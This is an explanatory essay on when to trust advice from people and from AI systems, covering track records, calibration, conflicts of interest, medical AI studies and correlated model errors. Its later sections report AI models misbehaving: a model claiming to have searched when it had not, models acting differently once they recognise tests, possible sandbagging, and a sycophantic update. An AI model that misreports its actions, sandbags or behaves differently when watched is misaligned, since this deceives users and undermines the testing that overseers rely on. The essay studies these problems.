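|---|---|
| Reasons, but not the decision | 40% |
| Both the decision and the reasons | 31% |
| The decision, but not the reasons | 29% |

The most popular adviser appealed to the participant's values but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour. This is surprising given Cheng and colleagues' finding that people trust a model more when it takes their side. Park and colleagues suggest that people may ask for advice partly to hear an alternative, and may prefer one that starts from what they care about.

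The result may have a simpler explanation. The researchers inferred each participant's favoured decision from the questionnaire instead of asking what the participant would do. A woman who puts friendship above achievement may still think it sensible to stay at home the night before an important presentation. In that case, the adviser that supposedly disagreed with her would have recommended what she already wanted to do.

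The preference disappeared when participants considered using the same advisers for new tasks, such as screening job applicants or responding to a conflict with someone close to them. This time they could also refuse all three. They did so in 12% of choices about whom to consult, 27% about whom to let draft a message for them to review, and 38% about whom to let act on their behalf. The tasks were the same for consulting and acting, so the rise from 12% to 38% reflects how much control participants would be giving up. The drafting tasks were different, so the 27% is harder to compare. All the choices were hypothetical, and participants couldn't see how the advisers would handle the new tasks.

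It seems reasonable that people are more cautious about letting an AI system act than about consulting it. They can check an adviser's argument and then ignore it, but to let a system act they have to predict what it will do. At AISI, even a system's correct answer about who would be harmed was a poor guide to what it would do.

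## Accurate advice from people

People also trust advisers who have been right before. A record of accurate advice can support trust in someone's ability even if he never explains his reasoning. For example, people may trust a gruff man's warnings of late frosts because his past warnings were accurate.

Listeners often have to judge an adviser's track record indirectly, by how confident he sounds, his credentials or his reputation. Credentials show that other experts once thought him competent. A reputation is what people believe about his record, which they may have heard only from each other. A weather forecaster could sound confident, hold a doctorate and have a loyal audience, and still be wrong about rain half the time.

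### How children choose whom to believe

Children start using people's past accuracy to decide whom to believe before they go to school. Koenig and Harris (2005), in *Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers*, had children listen to one speaker who named familiar objects correctly and another who got them wrong. The two speakers then gave different names for an object the children didn't know. Four-year-olds tended to believe the speaker who had been right, but three-year-olds did not.

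*Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants* (Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues, 2007) made the speakers easier to tell apart and varied how often each was right. Children watched films in which two women in different-coloured shirts named four familiar objects. One might call a ball a ball while the other called it a cookie. The women then gave different names to four unfamiliar objects. For example, one called a toilet flapper a "fep" and the other called it a "riff". The table shows how often children accepted the name given by the more accurate woman. Guessing would give 50%.

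| Familiar objects named correctly | Three-year-olds | Four-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 against 0 of 4 | 67% | 88% |
| 4 of 4 against 1 of 4 | 68% | 80% |
| 3 of 4 against 0 of 4 | 50% | 80% |

The three-year-olds seemed to distrust anyone who had made a mistake, so they had no preference when both women had made one. The four-year-olds might have been counting mistakes or following two simple rules, to trust people who are always right and distrust people who are always wrong. A second experiment compared a woman who was right three times out of four with one who was right once, so neither rule applied. Four-year-olds still accepted more names from the more accurate woman, although they were not clearly more likely to choose to ask her.

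The three-year-olds were not obviously too harsh. Nearly every adult knows what a shoe is, so a woman who calls one a nose is probably confused or joking. But most advisers make some mistakes, and someone who rejects every adviser who makes a mistake has no way to choose the better of two.

### How far people move towards advice

Psychologists study how adults use advice with a simple procedure called the judge-adviser system. A participant, the judge, estimates some quantity, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final estimate. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the judge moves:

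weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a woman guesses that a bridge is 100 metres long, an adviser says 160, and she changes her answer to 118. She has moved 18 of the 60 metres between the two estimates, so she gave the advice a weight of 0.3. If the bridge is 130 metres long, her answer is 12 metres short. Averaging the two estimates would have given her the exact answer.

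Averaging worked well here because her guess was too low and the advice was too high, so the errors cancelled. If the bridge were 90 metres long, she would have done better to ignore the advice. But the error of the average is never larger than the average of the two errors, so someone who can't tell which estimate is better will do at least as well, on average, by taking the midpoint as by picking one at random.

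Most people move less than halfway from their own estimate towards an adviser's. According to *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025), an early review found that they usually move 20% to 30% of the way, and a more recent one put the figure at 39%. The recent review, *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. They moved 32% of the way towards advisers whose descriptions suggested poor advice, 37% towards neutral ones and 48% towards those who seemed good. People therefore respond to signs of quality, but not very strongly.

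These averages combine different responses to advice. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues analysed more than 100,000 judgements from 49 studies and found that people often chose either their own estimate or the advice instead of blending them. Compromise was the most common response overall, but in some studies ignoring the advice was more common. An average weight of 0.3 could mean that everyone moves 30% of the way towards the advice, or that 40% of people keep their own estimate and the rest move halfway.

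Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, call this tendency egocentric discounting. They suggest that people favour their own opinion because they know their reasons for it but can't see the adviser's. Discounting makes participants less accurate in the laboratory, but *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a thesis chapter, defends it as a sensible habit in a world where trusting too readily can do serious harm. The habit would protect people from advisers who want to mislead them, which most laboratory advisers have no reason to do.

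### Why a reputation is easier to lose than to gain

Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that people form an opinion of an adviser quickly, and that bad advice then hurts a good reputation more than good advice helps a poor one. They connect this difference to a general tendency to give more weight to negative information about people.

The unevenness may be partly reasonable. Suppose good advisers are right 95% of the time and mediocre ones 70% of the time. A correct answer is only about 1.36 times as likely to come from a good adviser (95% against 70%), while a wrong answer is six times as likely to come from a mediocre one (30% against 5%). Even an unbiased listener would therefore need about six correct answers to make up for one mistake.

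The calculation depends on good advisers rarely being wrong. In a field where even the best are right only 55% of the time, such as predicting whether a share will beat the market, one mistake is very weak evidence that an adviser is bad. An investor who dismisses an adviser after one bad year may be underestimating how often good advisers are wrong.

### Calibration

Advisers usually indicate how sure they are, which can be useful if their confidence matches how often they are right. This match is called calibration. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on each of 100 days, it rains on about 80 of them.

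Calibration is how closely a person's confidence matches how often they are right, and it can differ between people who are equally accurate. Suppose two mechanics each diagnose 100 cars and get 70 right. One says she is certain every time. The other says he is certain about 50 of the cars, and is right about 48 of them. He calls his other 50 diagnoses guesses, and 22 of those are right. Unlike her customers, his know when to get a second opinion.

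Without other information, people tend to believe whoever sounds more confident. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun, Spellman and Hastie, 2007) examines what happens when mistakes come to light. According to the British Psychological Society, participants judged two witnesses to a car accident, one confident and one hesitant, and at first found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both had been wrong about something they had done earlier that day, participants found the hesitant witness more credible.

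MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded from two further experiments that people assume confidence is a sign of accuracy until they learn how well it matches the facts. It is sensible to hold a mistake less against a hesitant witness, since she has already warned her listeners that she may be wrong. Children seem to develop a similar approach. In *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch (2014) found that four- and five-year-olds preferred a confident speaker to a hesitant one, but that the older children were more willing to side with a hesitant speaker who had been right before.

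The correction works only if listeners find out about the mistakes. In the accident experiment, the researchers told them. A consultant who gives firm advice and moves to another client before anyone sees the results can keep sounding certain without losing credibility.

### Two experts who disagree

Suppose the man with torn knee cartilage sees a surgeon, who recommends the operation that his doctor advised against. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can reasonably decide which of two experts to believe without knowing enough to settle the question alone. He considers five kinds of evidence.

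The man could listen to the two of them argue. Many of the important statements in a medical argument are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice can't check them. But the man might notice that the doctor answers each of the surgeon's points while the surgeon never answers hers, which is some sign that she knows more. A quick, smooth reply is a weaker sign, because a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can give one without knowing much.

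He could also ask how many other experts agree with each side. Goldman's objection is that experts may copy one another, and he imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. If one expert, X, supports a claim and a second expert, Y, then agrees, the likelihood ratio for the claim becomes:

ratio from X alone × (chance that Y agrees when X is right / chance that Y agrees when X is wrong)

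Suppose X is twice as likely to support a claim if it is true as if it is false, so that X's support has a likelihood ratio of 2. The ratio stays at 2 if Y always agrees with X, or if Y agrees 80% of the time whether X is right or wrong. If Y is as reliable as X and supports the claim after investigating separately, the ratio rises to 4. A thousand followers who would agree with their guru either way therefore add nothing to the guru's opinion, and a few independent experts can outweigh a large group that depends on one source. Y's agreement can also be informative if Y has looked hard for flaws in X's reasoning.

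Credentials have a related weakness. Goldman treats them as a kind of agreement, because examiners pass candidates who have learned the methods and facts that the examiners accept. A qualification is therefore only as good as the field that awards it. He mentions the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals had impressive credentials but much less real expertise.

An expert's interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites an analysis of published economic studies of new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies with non-profit funding and 5% of those funded by drug companies. Some of that gap could exist without bias if companies mostly funded studies of their most promising drugs. Knowing the experts' interests also doesn't help a novice much when both experts have them. The surgeon may earn more by operating,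 and the doctor may want a shorter waiting list. A bias that everyone in a field shares is even harder for an outsider to see.

Goldman thinks that an expert's past record may be the best evidence of all. He argues that novices can judge some of an expert's answers without being experts themselves, because those answers become easy to check later. Few people in 2001 could work out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing in Santa Fe that day will be able to see whether there is one. Someone who can't repair an air conditioner can still tell whether it works after the repair. Luck is a poor explanation when an expert is often right about questions with thousands of possible answers.

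Novices often can't check an expert's track record. Goldman points out that a juror can't look up how often each expert witness has been right. He suggests that novices can extend their trust from experts with proven records to the people those experts train or recommend, though some experts are better teachers than others. He calls his conclusion mixed. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic and argues for giving up on the problem.

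Track records are also hard to interpret in medicine. The man will find out whether his knee improves, but not whether it would have improved with the other treatment. To judge the surgeon's advice by its results, he would need a study comparing many patients who had the operation with similar patients who didn't.

### What a clean record proves

Some people are rarely wrong because they make only safe claims. Bernard, Depierreux and Mascaro (2026), in *The Quantity-Competence Presumption*, let 225 children aged four to eleven choose between a speaker who said things like "a dibleur is a dibleur" and one who said things like "a dibleur is a bird". Even four-year-olds preferred to learn from the more informative speaker, although they couldn't know whether she was right. When her claims were clearly false, children preferred the other speaker. Adults can likewise check whether a forecaster's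 predictions are informative. If a late frost comes in one spring out of ten, a man who always predicts no frost will be right nine times out of ten, but neighbours who rely on him will lose their tomatoes when the frost comes.

A good record can also come from luck and selection. If 1,024 people each guess the results of ten coin tosses, on average one of them will get all ten right, and anyone who hears only from that person will be impressed.

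Even an honest record of hard questions leaves some doubt. Suppose a pharmacist has answered 300 questions about drug interactions without a mistake. If her true error rate is *p* and each question is independent, the chance of such a record is:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

If her error rate were 1%, the chance of 300 cases without an error would be about 5%, and with a higher rate it would be even lower. Statisticians would therefore say, with 95% confidence, that her error rate is no more than about 1%. Dividing three by the number of cases gives about the same limit, here 3/300, or 1%. This shortcut is less exact for short records. For the man who has predicted frosts correctly for ten springs, the full calculation gives an upper limit of about 26%.

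An error rate of 1% may be fine for restaurant recommendations, but at that rate a pharmacist who answers 5,000 questions a year would make 50 mistakes. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 correct answers in a row. Few human advisers could ever answer enough questions to show that their rate of serious mistakes is that low.

The calculation also depends on future questions being like past ones. If the 300 questions were all about common drugs, the pharmacist's answers are little evidence of how she will handle a new cancer treatment. A customer usually learns more by asking whether she has dealt with similar cases than by asking how long she has worked there.

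### Accurate advice without goodwill

The next case may also differ because the adviser has more to gain. Imagine a financial adviser who correctly answers 300 small questions about tax and pensions. He then recommends that his client put her life savings into a fund he controls, and disappears with the money. An honest adviser would have given the same 300 answers, so they were no evidence that he was honest. A patient fraudster gives good advice as long as he expects to gain more from keeping the client's trust than from stealing now.

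More correct answers to small questions wouldn't have helped the client decide whether to trust her adviser. She would have learned more if he had once advised her against a product that would have earned him a large commission. Even then, he might have been giving up that commission to earn a larger one later.

Young children already distinguish competence from commitment to some extent. In *Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions*, Pesch and Koenig (2018) studied how 75 three- and four-year-olds responded to someone who either kept or broke commitments to them. Whether the person kept them affected the children's willingness to wait for that person and share with them, but not whether the children learned from what the person said.

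Few advisers are fraudsters, but many have a conflict of interest, meaning they gain if the client chooses one option over another. A common remedy is to make them disclose the conflict. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) argues that disclosure can make the advice worse.

In their experiment, which Cain also describes in his doctoral thesis, 147 students acted as advisers or estimators. Advisers examined jars of coins closely and suggested a value for each. Estimators read a suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and then made their own estimate. They earned more for closer estimates. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator's answer was accurate. Others earned more when the answer was too high, and for half of these groups a note in large type under the suggestion said so.

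| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high estimates, undisclosed | Adviser paid for high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far the suggestion exceeded the adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Gap between the suggestion and the estimator's answer | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

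Disclosure more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration. Estimators moved a little further from the advice after the warning, but not far enough to make up for it. According to Cain and colleagues, the advisers may have exaggerated more because they felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned, and because they expected the estimator to discount what they said.

The jars were a slightly awkward test because students tended to undervalue them even when they had no reason to, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth. Chance could also just barely explain the fall in estimators' earnings. Cain ran a second experiment with 261 people, who estimated the sale prices of local houses and kept the same adviser for four rounds. He reports that disclosure affected earnings similarly.

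Other researchers have found that disclosure helps when clients learn how good the advice was and can punish bad advisers. Cain and Banker reply in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (2020) that those experiments made lying unrealistically easy to spot. Advisers knew the true value to within a narrow range, so a suggestion outside it had to be a lie. A doctor who takes consulting fees from a drug company may sincerely believe that its drug is best, and her patient can't tell from the disclosure how much the fees have affected her judgement. Cain has a stake in defending his earlier results, but the point about realism is valid regardless.

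Reputation may do more to keep advisers honest. In experiments reported in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021), advisers with a conflict of interest gave little self-serving advice when clients could see their records and use them to choose an adviser. Adding disclosure made the advice more biased, in a way clients found hard to detect. A record can therefore give an adviser a reason to be honest even if it doesn't prove that he is. That reason lasts only while he expects to gain more from future clients than from misleading this one, so it is weakest when he is about to retire or a client is about to hand over her life savings.

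## Accurate advice from AI systems

A pharmacist who answers 5,000 questions a year would need about six years, or 30,000 questions, without a mistake to show that her error rate is below one in 10,000. A language model can answer 30,000 questions in an afternoon. Researchers can also give the same questions to other models and to people, so differences in difficulty don't distort the comparison. As long as somebody knows the right answers, an AI system can have a longer and fairer record than any human adviser.

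### A record in medicine

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents work through a medical case together. Each case began with the patient's main complaint. The system had to decide which questions to ask and which tests to order, and then name the illness. Generalist physicians worked through the same cases and could consult reference materials. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* gives the share of correct diagnoses:

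| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| 325 more typical emergency cases | 80.3% | 46.8% |

With 304 cases, chance could easily move the system's score by about four percentage points in either direction, but the physicians scored 47 points lower. The tests the system chose would also have cost a third to a half as much as those the physicians chose.

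Diagnosis suits this kind of comparison better than treatment choice does, because doctors can often find out later what illness a patient had.

However, the study compared the system with generalists working alone. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out that specialists or teams of doctors usually handle cases this hard. The simulation also left out patients, who can forget a symptom or misunderstand a question. The score measured only whether the diagnosis was right, so it doesn't show whether patients would get better.

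Most of the skill seems to come from the language model inside the system. According to UA.News, OpenAI's GPT-5 got 78.9% of the hard cases right with a short prompt alone, and Microsoft's coordination added only about four points. Anyone with a phone could use GPT-5, so it might seem that the public already had a better diagnostician than most doctors.

### When members of the public ask

A randomised trial suggests that access to a skilled model is not enough. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and what they should do. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

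The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the descriptions directly. People who consulted the same models named one in less than 34.5% of cases, and people without an assigned model did at least as well.

In the conversations, people often left out details the models needed, and the models often mixed good suggestions with bad ones, leaving people to choose between them. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words and got opposite advice.

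Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with simulated patients, but the simulations did not predict the failures they saw with real people. This is a reason for caution about Microsoft's results too, since they come from simulated cases. However, all three models in the trial date from 2024, and much stronger ones have replaced them. A system that asks its own questions, as MAI-DxO does, may also get more of the missing details from a patient, but the patient still has to answer accurately and act on the right part of the reply.

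Inc. Russia describes a later study in *The Lancet* in which Google and the medical centre Beth Israel tested AMIE, Google's diagnostic system, in real urgent-care visits. Doctors watched the exchanges as they happened, a safeguard that someone asking a chatbot at home doesn't have.

### How people weigh a machine's advice

Accurate advice doesn't help people who ignore it, and for years psychologists disagreed about whether people trust machines too little or too much. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) let participants choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's, for example of how well business students would do. Participants who had watched the model make forecasts, and therefore make mistakes, were less willing to use it, even when they had seen it do better than the human forecaster.

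By contrast, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that participants relied more on the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from people. The participants were making estimates, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph.

The two results are compatible, because Logg's participants had generally not seen the algorithm make mistakes. People may expect machines to perform very well and quickly give up on one that makes a mistake. Giving up would be reasonable with a calculator, which should never be wrong, but not with an algorithm that forecasts students' grades, because even the best one is often wrong.

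Both experiments used algorithms that produced a number. A language model can discuss almost anything, so people now have to decide when to ask it instead of a person. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, gave 55 Colombian students 30 situations and asked whether they would consult an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest in each. Adults received 35% of the choices, AI 28% and peers 25%. The students mostly chose AI for factual questions, such as when the light bulb was invented, and people for social and moral ones.

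Students who put less trust in priests, peers and adults were more likely to choose AI. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas call this deferred trust: people who distrust other people rely instead on a machine that seems more neutral or competent. If they are right, some trust in AI has little to do with how accurate AI is. A woman whose last two doctors dismissed her symptoms may have good reason to distrust doctors, but she can't judge a chatbot from her experience with them.

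But the evidence for deferred trust is weak. The students had to pick one of five options, so anyone who rejected the three human ones had only machines left. The study's statistical models used trust and background to predict who would choose AI, and they were right only 61% to 71% of the time in the three situations the study examined most closely. In the nine situations where AI was most popular, students chose it 74% of the time, so guessing "AI" every time would have worked about as well.

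### What users think a model knows

People also have to decide how far to believe each answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, compared users' confidence in a model's answers with the model's confidence. A language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text, and the researchers used the probability of its chosen answer as the measure of its confidence. They showed people the answer with an explanation and asked how likely the answer was to be right.

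People overestimated how often the models were right. They were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than the models' own probabilities were. If a model sounds equally sure whether its probability is high or low, like the mechanic who was certain about every car, its users can't tell which answers to check.

The style of the answers widened this gap. Longer explanations made people more confident, even though the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. The models' probabilities contained useful information about which answers to doubt, but their usual wording left it out. When the researchers changed the wording to match those probabilities, adding phrases such as "I'm not sure" to doubtful answers, people judged the answers more accurately.

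The speed of an answer can mislead people too. The psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming had participants watch people or AI systems make decisions and judge how confident the decision-makers were. HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap* reports that participants took quick answers as confident, even when this wasn't justified. A person who hesitates is often unsure, but a chatbot may be slow because many people are using it, or quick because the company has switched to a smaller model.

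### Uneven skill

Even a user who knows a system's record and gives it the right weight has to infer from past answers how it will handle her next question. With a human expert, she can fill in much of what the record leaves out. A doctor who recognises rare diseases can almost certainly tell a patient when to call an ambulance, because medical schools teach and test both.

The same inference is risky with AI. In Bean and colleagues' trial, models tested on their own named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases but chose the right course of action, such as staying at home or going to hospital, in only 56.3%. Someone who had seen only the first figure would have trusted the models far too much to choose a course of action, which is the more urgent decision for most patients.

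Newer models are better at both kinds of task, but they remain uneven. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's assessment of its Claude Mythos 5.2 model from an exercise with teams of scientists. Anthropic found the model highly capable at reviewing literature and running computational analyses but poor at judging how new an idea was or which technical details mattered. A scientist who found its summary of 200 papers excellent might reasonably but wrongly trust it to pick an experiment worth doing.

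A record therefore has to match the task quite closely. Microsoft's 83% is good evidence of how well its system names an illness from a case file. It is much weaker evidence of how well the system would advise a man of 60 choosing between exercises and surgery, even though both tasks are medical and the second may look easier.

### New versions under an old name

A human adviser, such as a pharmacist, changes little from one day to the next, but a company can replace an AI model overnight without changing its name. OpenAI kept the name GPT-4o both when it released a sycophantic update to the model and when it withdrew that update.

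The accuracy of MAI-DxO varies even more, because the system can run on models from several companies. On the hard cases, it was right 83% of the time with GPT-5 but only about 69% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, according to UA.News. A hospital that bought the system after reading the 83% figure would need to know which model it was getting.

Newer versions are usually better, but not at everything. Inc. Russia reports that GPT-5.5 got 72% of the hard cases right without Microsoft's coordination, while the older GPT-5 got 78.9%. With coordination, GPT-5.5 got almost 87% right. So whether the newer model did better or worse depended on how someone used it.

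A new version can also behave badly in ways that its predecessors did not. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how GPT-5.1 began using its web browser as a calculator while telling users that it had run a search. Users could not have foreseen this from years of honest searches by earlier models.

Developers can retest every new version of an AI system on all the old questions before releasing it, whereas nobody can re-examine a pharmacist every time she learns something new. The tests give the developer a record of accuracy for the new version, but users benefit only if the company publishes the results and tells them which version they are using.

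### Copies that make the same mistakes

Suppose 10,000 people each ask a different pharmacist whether two particular drugs are safe together. If each pharmacist has a 1% chance of being wrong and they err independently, about 100 people get bad advice. Now suppose all 10,000 ask copies of one model, which is also wrong about 1% of drug pairs. Nearly everybody gets bad advice if this pair is among that 1%, and nobody does otherwise.

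The average number of mistakes is the same in both cases, so someone who cares only about her own chances can ignore the difference. It matters to a health service, which can cope with 100 scattered errors more easily than with 10,000 on one day. It also matters to anyone who wants a second opinion, because another copy of the same model, like one of the guru's followers in Goldman's example, doesn't give an independent one.

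Asking a different company's model helps, but both models may make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two people guessing at random among three wrong answers would match a third of the time. More accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

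Shared errors can also make a record seem like stronger evidence than it is. Suppose a model answers 30,000 questions without a mistake, but the questions are 300 problems, each worded 100 ways. If a model that solves a problem in one wording nearly always solves it in the others, the record provides little more evidence than 300 separate answers. It shows that the error rate is below about one in 100, whereas 30,000 separate answers would show that it is below about one in 10,000.

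A mistake in an AI model can harm many people, but correcting it can prevent it from harming anyone again. When a pharmacist learns of a dangerous drug combination she had missed, her own customers are safer, but when a developer corrects the same gap in a model, everyone who uses that model is safer.

### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition or suspicion that someone is testing it, makes records of AI systems harder to interpret. Driving tests have a similar problem. An examiner only sees how people drive with an examiner in the car, and most learners drive more carefully than usual during the test, even though few of them plan to speed afterwards.

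Recent models very often suspect that they are being tested. In one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A model may consider this possibility without believing it, and a model that does believe it may still behave as usual.

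A model's suspicion that it is being tested sometimes changes what it does. Anthropic's investigators read signs of a model's internal states while it worked, and a second model judged whether awareness of a test had shaped any of the first model's behaviour. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the second model judged that it had in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In the same post, cheema complains that Anthropic gives little idea of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

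In November 2026, two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, found that six models respected warnings less often in a test than in similar situations in the real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that every model did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. One might expect the reverse, that models behave better when they think someone is watching.

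The models' written reasoning suggests why. They mentioned being in a test in 57% to 84% of test runs, compared with 5% to 24% of real ones, and often guessed what the test was for. They respected the warning 61.3% of the time when they guessed correctly, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material, which is nearly the opposite. The models that made this wrong guess had apparently mistaken a genuine warning for a trap, which is more like misreading an exam question than deceit.

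This was one test with only six models, and the researchers could only roughly match test cases to real ones. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* points out that the models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use. A test can therefore help someone choose between two models even if it gives a poor estimate of how either will behave.

But adding more recognisable tests won't solve the problem. Suppose one model is careful everywhere and another is careful only when it recognises a test. Both will pass 10,000 tests that they recognise, so the likelihood ratio of a perfect score is one, as it was for the financial adviser's 300 small answers. Unlike the adviser, who planned to steal, the second model need not have a plan. Its training may have rewarded caution in situations that looked like tests.

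A poor test result can also be misleading. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes a concern in Anthropic's 2026 risk report that models might sandbag, or deliberately do worse in a test than they could. Anthropic also thinks models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

Evaluation awareness should do little to weaken a record of factual answers, because a model that knows which drugs are dangerous to combine probably knows it both in an exam and in a conversation. It does more to weaken evidence about conduct, such as whether a model admits a mistake or stays within its instructions when doing so makes a task harder.

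### Records from real use

If models recognise tests, developers could judge them by what they do when nobody is testing them. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a way to get much of this evidence before release. They take real conversations with an older model, delete its last reply and have the new model write a replacement. They then count how often the new replies contain something undesirable, such as a lie about which tools the model used, and use this to forecast the model's behaviour. After release, they can check the forecast against what the model does.

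OpenAI tried this on about 1.3 million conversations from users who had allowed it to use their data. For GPT-5.4, the researchers recorded their predictions for 20 kinds of bad behaviour before seeing the results. Across all the models studied, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, for example predicting 15 cases in 100,000 when there were 10. The worst forecasts were wrong by a factor of about ten. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that when a behaviour became much more or less common in a new model, the method predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for standard tests.

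The replayed conversations also looked like real ones. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as evaluations, about the same as the 5.4% of real conversations it misclassified, but it identified traditional tests almost every time. Realism is harder to achieve when a model uses tools, because another model has to simulate the tools' responses, and OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in those responses can reveal the simulation.

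So real use shows how a model usually behaves better than tests do, but it is a poor guide to rare disasters. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a sample of a million has only about a 10% chance of containing one, but a service that handled a billion conversations would produce about 100 such failures. Developers still need artificial tests to look for them. Monitoring also misses whatever the monitors don't recognise, and outsiders mostly have to trust the company's account of the results because the conversations are private.

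Records of real use also seldom show whether a model's advice was right. A company can check them for replies in which a model lied about running a search, because the evidence is in the conversation. But it usually can't tell whether the man with the bad knee should have had the operation, because he closes the chat and nobody reports back. Tests have known answers, but they may not resemble real use.

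UA.News reports that Microsoft plans to try MAI-DxO with consenting patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and compare its recommendations with those of the patients' doctors. Where they disagree, the hospital can follow the patient to find out whether the system or the doctors were right about the illness. This will build a record more slowly than having the system answer 30,000 questions in an afternoon, and the record will apply to the version of the system that the hospital used.

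## Shared social experience, between people and with AI

The fourth ground for trust is shared social experience. For example, a former soldier at a railway station might lend a stranger the fare home because both served in the same unit, at the same remote base, in the same winter. They were in different platoons and never met. The lender has known the man for ten minutes and has never taken his advice or asked him for reasons.

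Shared experience is easy to confuse with similarity, group membership and long acquaintance, which often accompany it. Two men who like fishing and vote the same way are similar, but they may not have been through the same things. If the borrower had joined the unit ten years after the lender left, they would have a group in common but would not have gone through the winter together. The lender may also have known his dentist for thirty years without ever serving with him. Researchers mostly study group membership, because it is easier to tell a student that a stranger attends the same university than to give two people a shared history. Much of the evidence about shared experience is therefore indirect.

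Shared experience could produce trust in at least four ways. It can help people predict each other, form a bond between them, lead them to expect fair treatment, or make them likely to need each other's goodwill later.

### Knowing the same rules

Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. The veterans both know that soldiers in their unit lent each other money and paid it back on payday. The lender doesn't have to explain that the fare is a loan, and the borrower can't plausibly claim he thought it was a gift.

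Sometimes common knowledge of a rule is enough to make people follow it. Hardin (2004), in *Internet Capital*, gives the example of driving on the right in North America. Once most drivers keep right, each driver is safer keeping right, so people can predict what strangers will do on the road without knowing their characters.

Repaying a debt is different, because a borrower who keeps the money is better off. Hardin, following the philosopher David Hume, argues that a very small society can uphold rules like repaying debts without a government, because everyone sees what everyone else does and a thief soon has to face the whole group. Life at the base was probably a little like that. A lender at a railway station can predict what the borrower will understand, but not whether he will repay the money.

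### Marching, singing and ice water

Armies still train soldiers to march in step, although advancing that way towards a machine gun would be close to suicide. Wiltermuth and Heath (2009), in *Synchrony and Cooperation*, tested whether moving together makes people cooperate. Thirty students walked around a campus in groups of three, some in step and some normally. In what seemed to be a separate experiment, each then secretly chose a number from 1 to 7, and their payoff was:

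$3.60 + $1.20 × (lowest number in the group) − $0.60 × (own number)

If all three choose 7, each gets $7.80. Someone who chooses 7 when another player chooses 1 gets only $0.60, while choosing 1 guarantees $4.20. So choosing a high number is a bet that nobody else will choose a low one. In the first round, students who had walked in step chose 5.4 on average, compared with 3.6 for the others. They also rated their trust in the group at 5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.1. In later rounds, the two sets of students no longer clearly differed in the numbers they chose.

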